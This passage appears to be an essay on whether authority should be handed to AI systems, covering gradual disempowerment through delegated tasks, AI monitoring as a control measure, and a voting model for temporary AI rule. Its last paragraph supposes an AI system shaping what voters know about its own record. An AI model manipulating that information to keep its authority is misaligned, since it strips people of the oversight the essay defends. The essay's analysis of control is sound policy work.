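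Many people who expect a handover don't want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, named his essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) after this expectation. In the lecture behind it, he said the industry agrees "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The expectation can help bring about a handover, since a company that expects its rivals to hand over authority has a reason to do so first.

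Opponents have found it easier to reject a handover than to propose an alternative. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) argues against a handover and opens with a talk Zhou had looked forward to, at which he realised that Claude had written every slide. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but thinks every plan for avoiding one is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak proposes using AI monitoring to keep people in control and to keep well-behaved AI systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz says even that would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

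Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful but hard to maintain. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly difficult to separate. Suppose a planning office lets an AI system sort applications, then propose conditions, then draft refusals. Each of these is a task, but if officials go on to accept 99% of its drafts, the system largely decides who may build, although nobody handed over governance. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way even to people who sincerely oppose handing over control.

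Drift and deliberate handover need different remedies. When authority drifts to AI systems, a manufacturer may want cheaper invoice processing and a planning office shorter queues, but neither wants the loss of control that many such delegations can add up to. If someone measures the combined effect and publishes it, most of the organisations involved may agree to common limits. People who favour a handover already know the result and want it. To change their minds, someone would have to show that AI systems can't be trusted with so much authority, or that nobody has the right to make this choice for everyone else.

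Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hold back from delegating partly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The case for a handover is a problem for this view because it concerns AI systems that make better decisions than people, and evidence that they are reliable becomes a reason to delegate more. Advice against delegating then needs a different basis, such as the value of people governing themselves even when they make worse decisions.

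Narayanan's other point, that the public can refuse, is still persuasive. Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, and schools, hospitals and governments would have to take part in any broad handover. But an AI company can hand its own research to AI systems without asking the public or these institutions. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated.

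A deliberate handover could at least be temporary. If a godlike AI were benevolent, voters who renewed its authority every ten years would get nearly everything a permanent grant would give them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its makers have misjudged it, and that voters would dismiss a bad system half the time and a good one 5% of the time. They would then have a 5% chance of escaping a bad ruler and a 4.5% chance of losing a good one. They could reappoint a good ruler at the next vote, but they could not remove a bad one that had permanent authority. The vote protects them only if they can still run the country without the system and the system hasn't shaped what they know about its record.
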